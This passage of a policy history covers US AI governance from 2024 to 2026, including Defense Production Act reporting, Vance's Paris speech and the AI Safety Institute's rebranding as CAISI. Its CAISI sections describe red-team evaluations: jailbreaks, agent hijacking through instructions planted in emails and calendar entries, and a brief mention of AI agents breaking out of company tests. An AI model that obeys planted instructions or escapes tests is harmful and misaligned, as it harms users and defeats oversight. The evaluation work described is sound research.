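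The objection has some historical support. The government had mostly used section 705 for one-time studies of particular industries, including the AI industry in 1994, whereas under the proposed rule it would have collected information indefinitely. When President George H. W. Bush signed a renewal of the Act in 1992, he complained that peacetime surveys of this kind would "intrude inappropriately" into the lives of business owners and workers.

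Bullock replied that critics could reasonably call the rule bad policy but would struggle to show that it was illegal. Nothing in section 705 limits the government to one-time surveys. Congress has also widened the Act's definition of national defense to include homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure. Presidents of both parties have used the Act for purposes far from weapons production, such as supplying California with natural gas during the energy crisis of 2000 and 2001.

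The companies that would have had standing to sue did not seem interested in suing. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI objected to mandatory reporting itself. Anthropic asked BIS to require reports twice a year instead of quarterly, allow more time to answer questions and handle the answers securely. OpenAI wanted BIS to collect only standardized information relevant to national security and to limit how it used that information.

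Bullock has the better legal argument, because the text of section 705 is broad and a demand for information is a modest use of the Act. His examples of past use defend the policy less well, since they could just as easily show that presidents have been stretching the Act for decades. Grabow (2026) draws that conclusion in *The Defense Production Act*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, and blames administrations of both parties. No court ruled on section 4.2, so the question remains open.

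When Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened in February 2026 to use the Act against Anthropic, this time Democrats complained of misuse (Senate Banking Committee, *Warren, Kim Statement on Reports Secretary Hegseth May Use DPA*). Hegseth wanted the military to be able to use Anthropic's AI without the company's restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that Biden had used only the Act's power to gather information. Hegseth was probably threatening to use Title I, the far more coercive power to compel companies to accept contracts.

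### The two orders of January 2025

Republicans had made the revocation a campaign promise in their July 2024 platform, where they pledged to repeal Biden's "dangerous Executive Order that hinders AI Innovation" and said it imposed left-wing ideas on the technology. In its place, they promised to support AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing". The platform did not mention the reporting duty or propose a replacement for it.

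Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day in office, as he had promised. The White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025) lists it as number 59 of 78 revoked items, between an order on COVID-19 vaccination and one on sanctions in the West Bank. The introduction justifies the revocations as a group, citing issues such as diversity programs, immigration and climate policy, but does not mention AI.

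Three days later, with Biden's order already revoked, Trump signed a second order, Executive Order 14179, which was entirely about AI. Its operative text, published in the Federal Register as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), refers to "the revoked Executive Order 14110". Many accounts still credit the second order with the revocation, including the OECD's policy database (2026), which also misdates it to January 20. The mistake is easy to make because the order's introduction includes the phrase "revokes certain existing AI policies and directives".

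Trump confirmed in a letter to Congress on March 17, 2025, published by the White House, that Executive Order 14148 had revoked Biden's AI order. He reported the change under the laws on national emergencies because Biden's order had amended Obama's order on the cyberattack emergency. The emergency remained in effect.

The OECD entry also makes a more serious mistake by describing the second order as revoking everything agencies had done under Biden's order. Trump instead asked officials to review those actions. His science adviser, his special adviser for AI and crypto, and his national security adviser were to look for any that conflicted with a new policy of sustaining "America's global AI dominance". Agencies would then suspend, revise or rescind the conflicting actions where the law allowed. If they could not do so at once, they were to grant every available exemption in the meantime.

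The order told the advisers to start immediately but did not set a deadline for finishing or require them to publish their findings. It did give Trump's advisers 180 days to write an AI action plan and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) 60 days to revise two memoranda on the government's own use of AI.

### What survived in the OMB memoranda

The more important of these memoranda, M-24-10, set rules in March 2024 for how federal agencies manage AI that could affect people's rights or safety, such as a system that helps decide who receives benefits. Agencies had until December 1, 2024, to adopt minimum practices for such AI or stop using it, although they could obtain extensions and waivers.

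OMB replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21 on April 3, 2025, about ten days after Trump's deadline. The new memorandum puts much more emphasis on adopting AI quickly but keeps most of the risk practices. It merges the old categories of "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI into one, "high-impact" AI.

| Practice | M-24-10 (Biden, 2024) | M-25-21 (Trump, 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before use | Required | Required |
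| Impact assessment | Required | Required |
| Monitoring during use | Required | Required |
| Staff training and human oversight | Required | Required |
| Human review or appeal | Required for AI affecting rights | Required for high-impact AI, where appropriate |
| Outside feedback | From affected communities | From end users and the public |
| Steps to find and reduce discrimination | Required for AI affecting rights | No separate requirement |
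| Notice to people harmed by a decision | Required for AI affecting rights | No separate requirement |
| Choice to opt out in favor of a human | Required where practicable | Dropped |

Agencies also kept their chief AI officers and their public lists of AI uses. They still had to stop using any high-impact system that did not meet the minimum practices, but they now had until April 2026 to comply and could exempt some pilot projects. The biggest cuts were to protections for individuals, especially against discrimination. This fits the administration's complaint about "engineered social agendas" in AI at the start of the January 23 order.

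One reason so much survived is that a 2020 law on AI in government required OMB to have guidance of this kind, though Trump could change its contents. The reporting duty had no such protection, because section 705 allows but does not require the government to collect information from AI developers.

### How much did developers gain?

Revoking Biden's order arguably changed little. Most of its instructions were one-time tasks, such as writing a report or hiring staff, and the Biden White House announced in October 2024 that agencies had completed all of the more than one hundred tasks due in the first year. Revocation could not undo finished work, and NIST had already published the two voluntary guides for developers that the order requested, one on the risks of generative AI and one on secure software. Companies could continue to use them.

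This argument holds for most of the order but not for section 4.2. Developers were supposed to report "on an ongoing basis", so the task could never be finished. The voluntary commitments and testing agreements outlasted the order, but section 4.2 was the only part of federal policy that required frontier developers in general to tell the government about their models and tests.

In practice, the duty was weaker than this description suggests. Companies had to answer the January 2024 survey, but the rule that would have required regular updates was still a draft when Trump revoked the order. In the proposed rule, BIS asked companies for any changes "since the survey", which suggests that it had not been collecting updates systematically. The revocation therefore mainly spared developers a regular duty that was about to begin.

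The revocation mattered more because it came just as companies were starting to release the models the duty was designed for. In September 2024, almost no model in use had taken 10^26 operations to train. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Grok 3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025, took well over that amount. xAI did not sign a testing agreement until May 2026.

For almost a year after the revocation, frontier developers had no comparable federal or state reporting duty. California's law ended that gap in January 2026, but it does not give the federal government the list of planned training runs and large clusters that BIS would have received. Trump's June 2026 order on frontier models includes some tasks similar to those in Biden's order, as the Congressional Research Service observes, but companies take part voluntarily.

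The change of administration mattered more for the reporting rule than for licensing. No licensing bill was close to passing in January 2025, but BIS only had to issue a final version of the reporting rule. The two leading developers that commented had accepted the idea, and a Democratic successor to Biden would probably have finished it. The rule would still have been at some risk, because most powers under the Defense Production Act, including section 705, expire unless Congress renews them. They lapsed in October and November 2025.

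The underlying power survived the revocation. The Defense Production Act's next expiry date was September 30, 2026, but the administration was still using it that October to increase fuel production, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act*. In November, Newsroom America carried a Pentagon announcement that BIS would survey about 500 organizations involved in additive manufacturing (industrial 3D printing). As long as the Act stays in force, a president could order a similar survey of frontier AI developers without a new law.

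## Vance's speech at the Paris summit in February 2025

On February 11, 2025, Vice President JD Vance told world leaders and technology executives at the AI Action Summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. The speech was his first major policy address as vice president and came three weeks after Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI. It changed no law and was weaker than a voluntary commitment, because no company or government promised anything in return.

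Vance used the speech to tell foreign governments what the new administration would resist. He invited them to copy the American approach "if it makes sense for your nations", but said that America "cannot and will not accept" foreign governments tightening rules on American technology companies. His listeners had reason to take this seriously, because Trump had just decided to put tariffs on steel and aluminum. According to *JD Vance says AI is ‘on par with the invention of the steam engine’* (Adamson and Madhani, 2025), Vance had also floated rethinking American commitments to NATO if Europe cracked down on Elon Musk's social network X.

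The speech mattered less at home, because Trump had already ordered officials in January to write an AI action plan. Vance only described the plan's direction.

### The four priorities

Vance spoke for about 15 minutes (full transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks*, 2025). He began by saying that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and then listed four priorities.

Vance first said he wanted American AI to remain the world's "gold standard" and the United States to be other countries' preferred partner. He argued that American companies already had the chip designs, algorithms and applications, and said the administration would ensure that the most powerful systems were American-built and ran on American chips. He warned that countries buying cheap, subsidized technology from authoritarian governments would let those governments into their information networks. He said the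 administration would also protect American AI and chips from theft and misuse, and stop adversaries from acquiring dangerous capabilities. Vance therefore promised some government controls while attacking regulation.

The second priority was to avoid excessive regulation. Vance compared AI to the steam engine and argued that a new industrial revolution would never happen if regulation deterred innovators from taking risks. He credited America's "open regulatory environment" with encouraging experiments and investment. He expected the world to spend roughly $700 billion on AI in 2028, with more than half going to the United States.

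Vance's third point was that AI should be free of ideological bias. His examples were image generators that had depicted George Washington as black and American soldiers of the First World War as women. He promised that AI systems developed in America would never restrict citizens' free speech, but did not explain how the government would guarantee this while avoiding regulation of AI.

The fourth priority was a "pro-worker" path for AI. Vance predicted that AI would raise workers' wages by making them more productive, and that it would never replace human beings. He said schools would teach students to supervise AI tools, and workers would have a say in major federal policy decisions.

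Vance said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. Near the end of the speech he added a qualification that many accounts leave out: "this doesn't mean, of course, that all concerns about safety go out the window". But he said that focus mattered, and that it now had to be on opportunity.

Vance also told a story about holding the Marquis de Lafayette's sword, and compared AI to such weapons, which are dangerous in the wrong hands but useful in the right ones. The comparison fits his promise to keep AI from adversaries, but it leaves out the possibility that an American company might lose control of its own model or release one that criminals could exploit.

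Supporters welcomed the change of subject. Michael Richards (2025), of the US Chamber of Commerce, called it a much-needed shift away from treating AI as inherently a safety issue. Critics thought the timing was wrong. Laura Caroli argued in CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* that the abilities and risks of frontier models had grown enormously since the first summit. More than a hundred contributors had published the first International AI Safety Report a week before Vance spoke, and he did not respond to it.

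### Which regulation did Vance mean?

Vance named two laws, both European. The Digital Services Act sets rules for how online platforms handle illegal and harmful content, and he objected to its effect on content that governments consider misinformation. He complained that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, left smaller firms facing endless legal costs or the risk of huge fines, and that some firms had simply blocked European users.

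Neither law is mainly about AI. The EU's comprehensive AI law, the AI Act, took effect in August 2024, but Vance did not mention it by name.

No federal rule then in force fit Vance's description either, because Biden's order had been revoked and the reporting rule was unfinished. The Biden-era rule on exports of AI chips and model weights came closest, but it had not yet taken effect. It was also partly meant to keep AI away from adversaries, as Vance promised to do in Paris.

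Vance's own evidence also suggests that Biden had not been stifling the industry. The investment boom he praised had grown largely under Biden, and he credited the United States with "preserving" an open regulatory environment, which implies that it already had one. The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, a favorable review from a free-market think tank, calls Biden's approach "fundamentally fear-based". That may fairly describe the tone of Biden's documents, but they placed only light duties on developers.

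A defender of Vance could reply that he was warning about future regulation. Biden's rules were light partly because they were unfinished, and the licensing proposals of 2023 would have gone much further. This is the best reading of Vance's claim, but it makes the claim hard to test, because nobody had regulated frontier models strictly enough to see the effects.

Europe offers some indirect evidence. The R Street Institute blames layers of digital regulation for discouraging innovation and investment there, and the compliance costs that Vance described are real. But he also complained that European countries were deindustrializing and driving reliable power off their grids, which would hold back AI under any set of rules. American companies had built the leading models while complying with the GDPR for their European customers. The evidence supports the claim that regulation can burden small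 firms and drive some services out of a market, which is much weaker than Vance's claim that it could kill the industry.

European leaders accepted part of Vance's complaint. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, spoke directly after him. She said that AI had to be safe and have people's confidence, but also promised to cut red tape. President Emmanuel Macron of France also favored less red tape in his closing address, according to DW, although he thought that trustworthy AI required regulation. Vance left before both speeches.

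### Did large companies want safety rules to shut out rivals?

Vance said that those demanding the most aggressive regulation were very often companies that already dominated the market. He argued that when such a company asks for safety rules, governments should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the company.

The suspicion was reasonable. Altman had asked Congress for licensing in 2023, when OpenAI was already a leader, and both OpenAI and Anthropic had accepted mandatory reporting in 2024. A large company can spread the cost of lawyers and tests over far more customers than a small one. Even supporters of regulation, such as Anderljung and colleagues, had acknowledged this problem.

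The design of the American proposals weakens the charge, because Romney's framework and the draft reporting rule were aimed at the largest models, which few companies could afford to train. A startup building applications on someone else's model would have had nothing to report. The charge is stronger for a company trying to catch up with the leaders, since it would have to comply just as it became a serious competitor.

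By the time Vance spoke, his description also no longer fitted Altman, its most obvious example. Adamson and Madhani reported that Altman, who was at the same summit, told Sky News that Europeans "don't have to regulate more" when asked about AI rules. The following month, Fortune (2025) reported that the leading American AI companies were stepping up their lobbying against parts of the EU's AI Act. Many companies had kept the safety commitments they made at the previous summit, but according to CSIS they used the stage in Paris to show new products, and none presented its safety framework.

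Anthropic fits Vance's account better. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the summit a "missed opportunity". White's *AI safeguards debate marches on for US policymakers, AI developers* reports that in September 2026 he urged companies to slow the development of frontier AI, and that OpenAI and xAI backed him. A slowdown could protect the leaders from challengers, but it would hurt the leaders most, so their motives cannot be inferred from the proposal.

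Vance's question about motives is worth asking, but the answer is not enough to judge whether a rule is good. A large drug company may profit from safety trials that its small rivals cannot afford, and the trials may still benefit patients.

### The declaration that the United States did not sign

The United States and Britain declined to sign the summit's closing statement. The text published by the Prime Minister of Canada lists 58 countries as signatories, including China and India, along with the EU and the African Union Commission. Reports of "60 countries" probably count the two bodies as countries. Climate Action lists 61 countries and the same two bodies.

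The statement would not have obliged the United States to regulate anything. The signatories wanted wider access to AI, sustainable and trustworthy systems, and more international cooperation. They also wanted to avoid market concentration, an aim that Vance's complaint about incumbents seems to support. Its practical measures were modest and included a platform for public-interest AI projects and a network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs.

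The Law Gazette noted that the American government did not give its reasons for refusing to sign. CSIS reports that American officials objected to the emphasis on multilateralism and to references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. If so, the refusal had little to do with safety rules. The Future of Life Institute had urged countries not to sign for nearly the opposite reason, because it found the text vague and unambitious.

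The speech does not appear to have changed anyone's decision about signing. PYMNTS reported that a source close to the organizers had expected the American refusal. The Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2025) records that member states endorsed the statement on February 6, five days before Vance spoke.

The summits had already been moving away from safety. The first, at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, focused only on safety and produced a declaration with 29 signatories. The declaration from the Seoul summit in May 2024 had 11 signatories, and companies also made safety commitments there. Macron invited more than 1,000 people to the Paris summit and planned it around investment and the adoption of AI. Vance pushed the discussion further in that direction.

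### Britain

A British government spokesperson told the BBC that Britain did not sign because the declaration lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal well enough with harder questions about national security. Baroness Twycross (2025), a government minister, gave the same explanation to another member of the House of Lords in July 2025. The prime minister's office denied that it was following the United States (BBC, *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*). Britain did sign other summit agreements, on sustainability and cybersecurity.

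Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI and society, found it hard to identify what the government disagreed with. UKAI, a trade body, cautiously welcomed the decision and hoped it would preserve opportunities to work with American partners. The University of Oxford's *Expert Comment* on the summit attributes the refusal partly to alignment with the United States and partly to Britain's preference for lighter regulation than the EU's. That account seems the most plausible, since the government had both motives and either would have been enough.

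Three days after the speech, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said its work "won't change". It would study dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and fraud, and a new team would work with the Home Office on criminal misuse. The UK government said in its announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, that the institute would not focus on "bias or freedom of speech".

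That last phrase could have been meant to reassure Washington. The British government is unlikely to have planned a new name, a new team and an agreement with Anthropic in the three days after Vance's speech, so officials may well have been anticipating American views that were already public before he reached Paris. The US institute changed its name in June.

### The EU's liability proposal

The European Commission adopted its 2025 work program on the day of the speech, including a plan to withdraw the AI Liability Directive. This 2022 proposal would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to win compensation. Courts could have ordered companies to hand over technical documents and, in some cases, could have presumed that the AI system had caused the harm unless the company showed otherwise.

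*Commission withdraws AI liability directive after Vance attack on regulation* (Datta and Hartmann, 2025) reported that the Commission had added the directive to its list of withdrawals in the final version of the program. This is the best evidence of American influence, because it suggests the Commission decided late. Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn* also reported that the Commission was still working on the proposal in July 2024, when it circulated an updated text.

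The Commission's stated reason was that it saw "no foreseeable agreement" on the proposal. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, denied yielding to American pressure. Her denial is weak evidence because, as Tech Policy Press pointed out, the EU would have lost credibility by admitting it. In April, she told members of the European Parliament that each member state would have implemented the directive differently, and that the EU should fully apply the AI Act before adding new rules (Kroet 2025, *EU Tech Commissioner defends scrapping of AI Liability rules*).

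The proposal's history supports her. It had made no significant progress since 2022, and in January 2025 a member of the European Parliament had called it "premature and unnecessary" in a draft opinion for one of the two committees handling it. Axel Voss, the lead member on the other committee, wanted to continue work on it. Cristina Frattone similarly argues in Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) that American opposition may have influenced the Commission, but that the proposal's prospects were already poor. The speech itself is an unlikely cause, because the Commission would have had to act on it within hours. Months of wider American pressure and technology industry lobbying for simpler rules could more easily have swayed the decision.

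### After Paris

The administration kept Vance's message but later signed a summit declaration. At the next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, the United States signed the closing declaration along with 91 countries and international organizations, according to Brookings. In his speech there, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, still said that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI.

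The Digital Services Act, which Vance had attacked by name, remained in force, and by September 2026 the EU was applying its strict rules to ChatGPT. That month, American officials used a G20 meeting in North Carolina to urge other countries to avoid Europe's approach. Virkkunen told Axios (*EU tech chief*, 2026) that the two sides often ended up addressing "very similar concerns", with American safeguards emerging through state laws and court cases. By then, the Trump administration was reviewing some frontier models before release, under a framework it called voluntary.

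## The AI Safety Institute's change of name and mandate

On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute (AISI) the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It stayed inside NIST and kept its agreements with companies and most of its testing work. It lost its general mandate to study AI safety and gained duties more closely tied to international competition. The bigger disruption came in 2026, when the White House removed a new director after four days and officials told the center to stop publishing its evaluations.

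The center changed its name again in the fall of 2026, this time without a real change of mandate. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists almost the same duties as Lutnick did, with "SI" in place of "AI". "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI of every kind.

### The institute before 2025

The Biden administration announced AISI in November 2023, around the time of the Bletchley summit. The Commerce Department gave it three jobs: to help develop standards for the safety, security and testing of AI models, to develop standards for authenticating AI-generated content, and to provide places where researchers could test models for new risks.

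AISI was not a regulator, and Congress had not passed a law establishing it. It was also small. The EA Crux Project's wiki entry *US AI Safety Institute* puts its first budget at $10 million and dates Elizabeth Kelly's appointment as director to February 2024. By the end of that year, more than 280 organizations had joined AISI's research consortium.

Under the agreements of August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic would give AISI access to major new models before and after release, and AISI would suggest safety improvements. AISI and its British counterpart then jointly tested models' skills in biology, cyber operations and software development. They published results for an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and for OpenAI's o1 in December. Much of AISI's work therefore already concerned threats to national security before Trump took office.

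### How a voluntary test works

Under a signed agreement, the hypothetical company Alder gives government examiners access to its new model before release, often to a version with its safeguards reduced or removed. A model that refuses a dangerous request may still be able to carry it out, and a determined user may find a way past the refusal.

The examiners then measure what the model can do. They might give it a program with a known flaw and see how close it gets to a working exploit, meaning code that uses the flaw to take control of a computer. They can also test the public version with its safeguards on, to see how easily someone could trick it into helping. Experts from other agencies may take part and give feedback through a group called the TRAINS Taskforce. According to NIST, the 2026 agreements also support testing in classified settings.

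Finally, the examiners tell Alder what they found, and Alder decides what to fix. OpenAI and Anthropic both described this kind of work in September 2025. CyberScoop reported that government researchers had found a range of previously unknown vulnerabilities and attack techniques. OpenAI said, for example, that CAISI had found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. Together, the flaws could have let an attacker take over the computer session. OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

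A company has good reason to welcome findings like these, because it gets expert testing and can fix the problem before customers notice. Alder might be less pleased to learn that its model could help someone build a weapon and that there was no quick fix. The agreement is weakest in that case, because following the examiners' advice would be expensive.

### The first months of 2025

Kelly left AISI in February 2025. That month, news outlets reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss up to about 500 recently hired employees, a category that included much of the young institute's staff. The first dismissals, in March, affected roughly 70 employees across all of NIST.

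NIST also rewrote its agreement with members of the research consortium. Wired reported in March that the new version no longer mentioned "AI safety", "responsible AI" or "AI fairness" among the skills expected of members. NIST instead asked them to prioritize reducing ideological bias, in language close to Trump's January order on AI. These instructions show what the administration wanted from outside partners, but they are weaker evidence about the institute's own examiners. The institute's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic continued.

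In February 2025 the institute also announced a new testing partnership with Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models. The partnership produced its first result 20 months later.

### What Lutnick kept, dropped and added

The Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) sets out six duties for the renamed center. The table compares them with AISI's earlier work.

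| Area of work | AISI, 2023 to 2024 | CAISI, from June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Guidelines and voluntary standards | For safety, security and testing | Kept, for security |
| Agreements with developers | OpenAI and Anthropic | Kept, still voluntary |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | Biology, cyber operations, software development | Kept, with a focus on cyber, biological and chemical risks |
| Work with other agencies | TRAINS Taskforce | Kept |
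| Authenticating AI-generated content | A founding task | Not mentioned |
| Comparing American and foreign AI | Not a founding task | Added |
| Searching foreign models for backdoors and hostile influence | Not a founding task | Added |
| Foreign governments | Cooperation with other safety institutes | Guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology |

The statement uses the word "safety" only in the institute's old name. Lutnick also told the center to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The phrase seems meant to exclude social harms like discrimination and more speculative dangers, like a future model escaping human control. But "such as" makes the list open-ended, so an examiner who wanted to study loss of control could argue that it had become demonstrable. That argument would have been easy to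 make after AI agents broke out of several companies' tests in the summer of 2026.

Lutnick justified the change by saying that national security had been used as a cover for "censorship and regulations" and that these standards would no longer limit innovators. This described AISI poorly, since its guidelines were voluntary and it had no power to censor. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) more accurately reported that the center would focus more on the potential of commercial AI while still evaluating AI systems for safety and vulnerabilities.

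The duty to oppose foreign regulation made Vance's message from Paris part of a technical body's mandate. Britain continued to work with the center, though the duty could have made other governments reluctant to do so. The international network of safety institutes that AISI had helped to launch in 2024 also survived, though it too dropped "safety" from its name. It met in Seoul in July 2026 as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, according to UK AISI.

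### The agreements of 2026

When CAISI announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on May 5, 2026, it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced, unreleased models. The announcement does not break down this total by year, so the total could include AISI's tests from 2024 and does not prove that testing had sped up. The new agreements are better evidence of growth, because they raised the number of leading American developers under agreement from two to five.

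Within a week, the Commerce Department had removed its announcement from its website. Rozen (2026) reported for Reuters in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* that the old link first gave an error message and then redirected to CAISI's site. Neither the department nor the White House immediately explained the removal. NIST's site has its own version of the announcement, and there is no sign that anyone cancelled the agreements.

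A spokesperson told Axios that the partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic were also "ongoing". Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* still used language that AISI could have used, saying the company's agreements with CAISI and the British institute would help reduce "national security and large-scale public safety risks".

That same month, NIST also renamed the research consortium. NIST announced that the consortium would now focus on AI innovation and adoption, but that all six of its task groups would work on measuring and evaluating AI.

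### The evaluations of Chinese models

CAISI's best-known publications are about Chinese models. The first, published on September 30, 2025, evaluated several models from DeepSeek. Under a common jailbreak, a prompt written to get around a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Agents built on that model were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker. The DeepSeek models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models did.

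CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and GLM-5.2, made by the Beijing company Z.ai, in July. Both are open-weight models, which anyone can download. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also includes scores for the DeepSeek model and three American ones.

| Test (score in percent) | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
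| ExploitBench: building exploits | 21.4 | Not tested | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive: hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 32 (estimate) | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench: rewriting software in another language | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| GPQA Diamond: graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| PUMaC 2024: high school competition mathematics | 95.5 | 96.4 | 97.3 | 96.4 | 97.7 |

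The Chinese models score almost as well as the American ones on the science and mathematics tests, partly because every model scores above 90 percent, so the tests no longer distinguish them well. The gaps are much wider on the hacking and software tests. PortBench is especially useful because CAISI wrote it and has not published it, so developers cannot train their models on the questions.

CAISI also combined its tests into a single scale, on which 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of solving a task. If one model solves half of a set of equally hard tasks, a model 400 points higher would solve about 91 percent of them. On this scale GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was roughly level with GPT-5.2 from December 2025, which put it about six months behind. In cyber skills alone, it matched a model four months older.

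Much of the report is recognizably safety research. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests in one test, but none of ten tasks that involved building exploits without an obviously malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biological questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models CAISI tested. CAISI added that anyone who runs an open-weight model can remove its safeguards altogether, so these results show only how easy it is to misuse the model through prompts.

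CAISI had a political interest in finding that American models were ahead, since Lutnick had also asked it to promote American innovation. Its methods offer some protection against bias. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers with the settings Z.ai recommended, and checked that it could reproduce two of the company's published scores. It also reported results that favored the Chinese model. None of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks, which hide malicious instructions in material such as emails and calendar entries, worked against GLM-5.2.

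### The order to stop publishing

On June 9, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that Trump administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government implemented Trump's June 2 executive order. That order gave classified testing of models' cyber skills to other agencies. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, summarizing the Journal's article, names National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of the officials. The officials worried that people could misuse advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI could continue testing and share its results within the government.

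A public report might help attackers choose a model to steal or misuse, but it can also help businesses avoid an unsafe one. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, made the second argument in a letter his office published on June 30 (*Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). He cited CAISI's findings about security flaws in DeepSeek's models and asked the White House to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible".

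CAISI published again the next month, releasing its GLM-5.2 assessment on July 17, according to NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). CAISI also worked with the British institute on a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model from the company Moonshot AI. The two bodies found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations.

So either the halt was narrower than first reported, or officials soon relaxed it for Chinese models. Secrecy about dangerous abilities cannot fully explain what officials halted and what they allowed, because the GLM-5.2 report includes hacking scores for Mythos Preview, a version of the American model that had caused much of the alarm.

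CAISI did drop one topic, Chinese propaganda and censorship. In an August letter to Lutnick, Representative Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, complained that CAISI no longer published findings on it. The administration had called for such research in its own AI Action Plan. The GLM-5.2 report supports the complaint, since it has sections on general ability, cyber skills, hijacking and safeguards but none on censorship, which CAISI had measured in its DeepSeek report the year before.

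The center was still issuing guidance in the fall, so the Associated Press went too far in November when it reported that the center "has stopped publishing its research", in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The guidance included a draft on how to measure uplift, the extra help a model gives someone beyond what they already know. NIST is taking comments on the draft until February 22, 2027. In October the partnership with Scale also produced DualChem, a test of 600 chemistry questions that could serve good or bad purposes. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported that Scale tried the test on about 30 frontier models and found that they usually answered even when they had recognized a question as potentially dangerous.

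The public is missing full reports on American models, like the two that AISI published with its British partner in late 2024. CAISI's main reports since June 2025 have been about Chinese models, with American ones as a comparison, although most of the advanced models Americans use come from the companies that signed its agreements.

### Directors and money

The center has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 it hired Collin Burns, a respected researcher who had worked at Anthropic, and the White House removed him four days later. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes the decision partly to the administration's hostility toward Anthropic. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, according to PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* (2026). NIST director Arvind Raman took over temporarily, and the center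 still had no permanent director in November.

Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the center's leaders to report informally to one of its offices. Critics feared that officials might soften findings that embarrassed the AI industry. Others thought that closer ties to the president could bring the center more attention and money. Both could happen, but scientists who expect to lose their jobs over unwelcome results have less protection under an acting director.

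Funding has been short under both presidents. The center receives $10 million a year, the same as AISI's first budget. Transformer counts about $15 million for 2026 because it includes half of a $10 million loan from a government technology fund. It estimates that the British institute has almost six times as much money and more than three times as many staff. A think tank quoted in Federal News Network's *WH ‘studying’ AI security executive order* (2026) wanted Congress to provide $50 million to $100 million a year.

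The House Science Committee approved a smaller increase in June 2026, when it advanced a bill from Jay Obernolte, who had co-led the House task force on AI. The bill would write the center into law for the first time, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), and its text includes $20 million in funding, according to Transformer. A law would make the center harder to abolish but would not require anyone to follow its advice.

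### Did the safety work end?

Observers disagreed from the start about what the change of name meant. Paulo Carvao (2025), writing a month after Lutnick's announcement, saw a shift from reducing long-term risks toward innovation, speed and global competition. Chris MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, saw "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". MacKenzie works for Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that favors AI safeguards, so he had no obvious reason to play down a retreat from safety.

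MacKenzie was right about the dangers that AISI was actually testing for in 2024. The center still examines models before release for their ability to help with weapons and cyberattacks, and now does so for more companies. In mid-2026 it still employed Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher formerly at OpenAI, as its head of AI safety. The Scale partnership has lasted through two name changes, and the company told FedScoop that the idea dated from AISI's early days. The government chose chemistry as its first subject.

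Carvao's reading fits the rest of the old mandate better. Lutnick left out authenticating AI-generated content, and NIST stopped asking its partners for skills in AI fairness. A researcher who sees AI safety mainly as protection from discrimination or deception would reasonably say that the government abandoned it. Carvao also expected less public accountability, and the events of 2026 confirmed this. Lutnick's statement had not required secrecy, however, and had promised more evaluations of American models.

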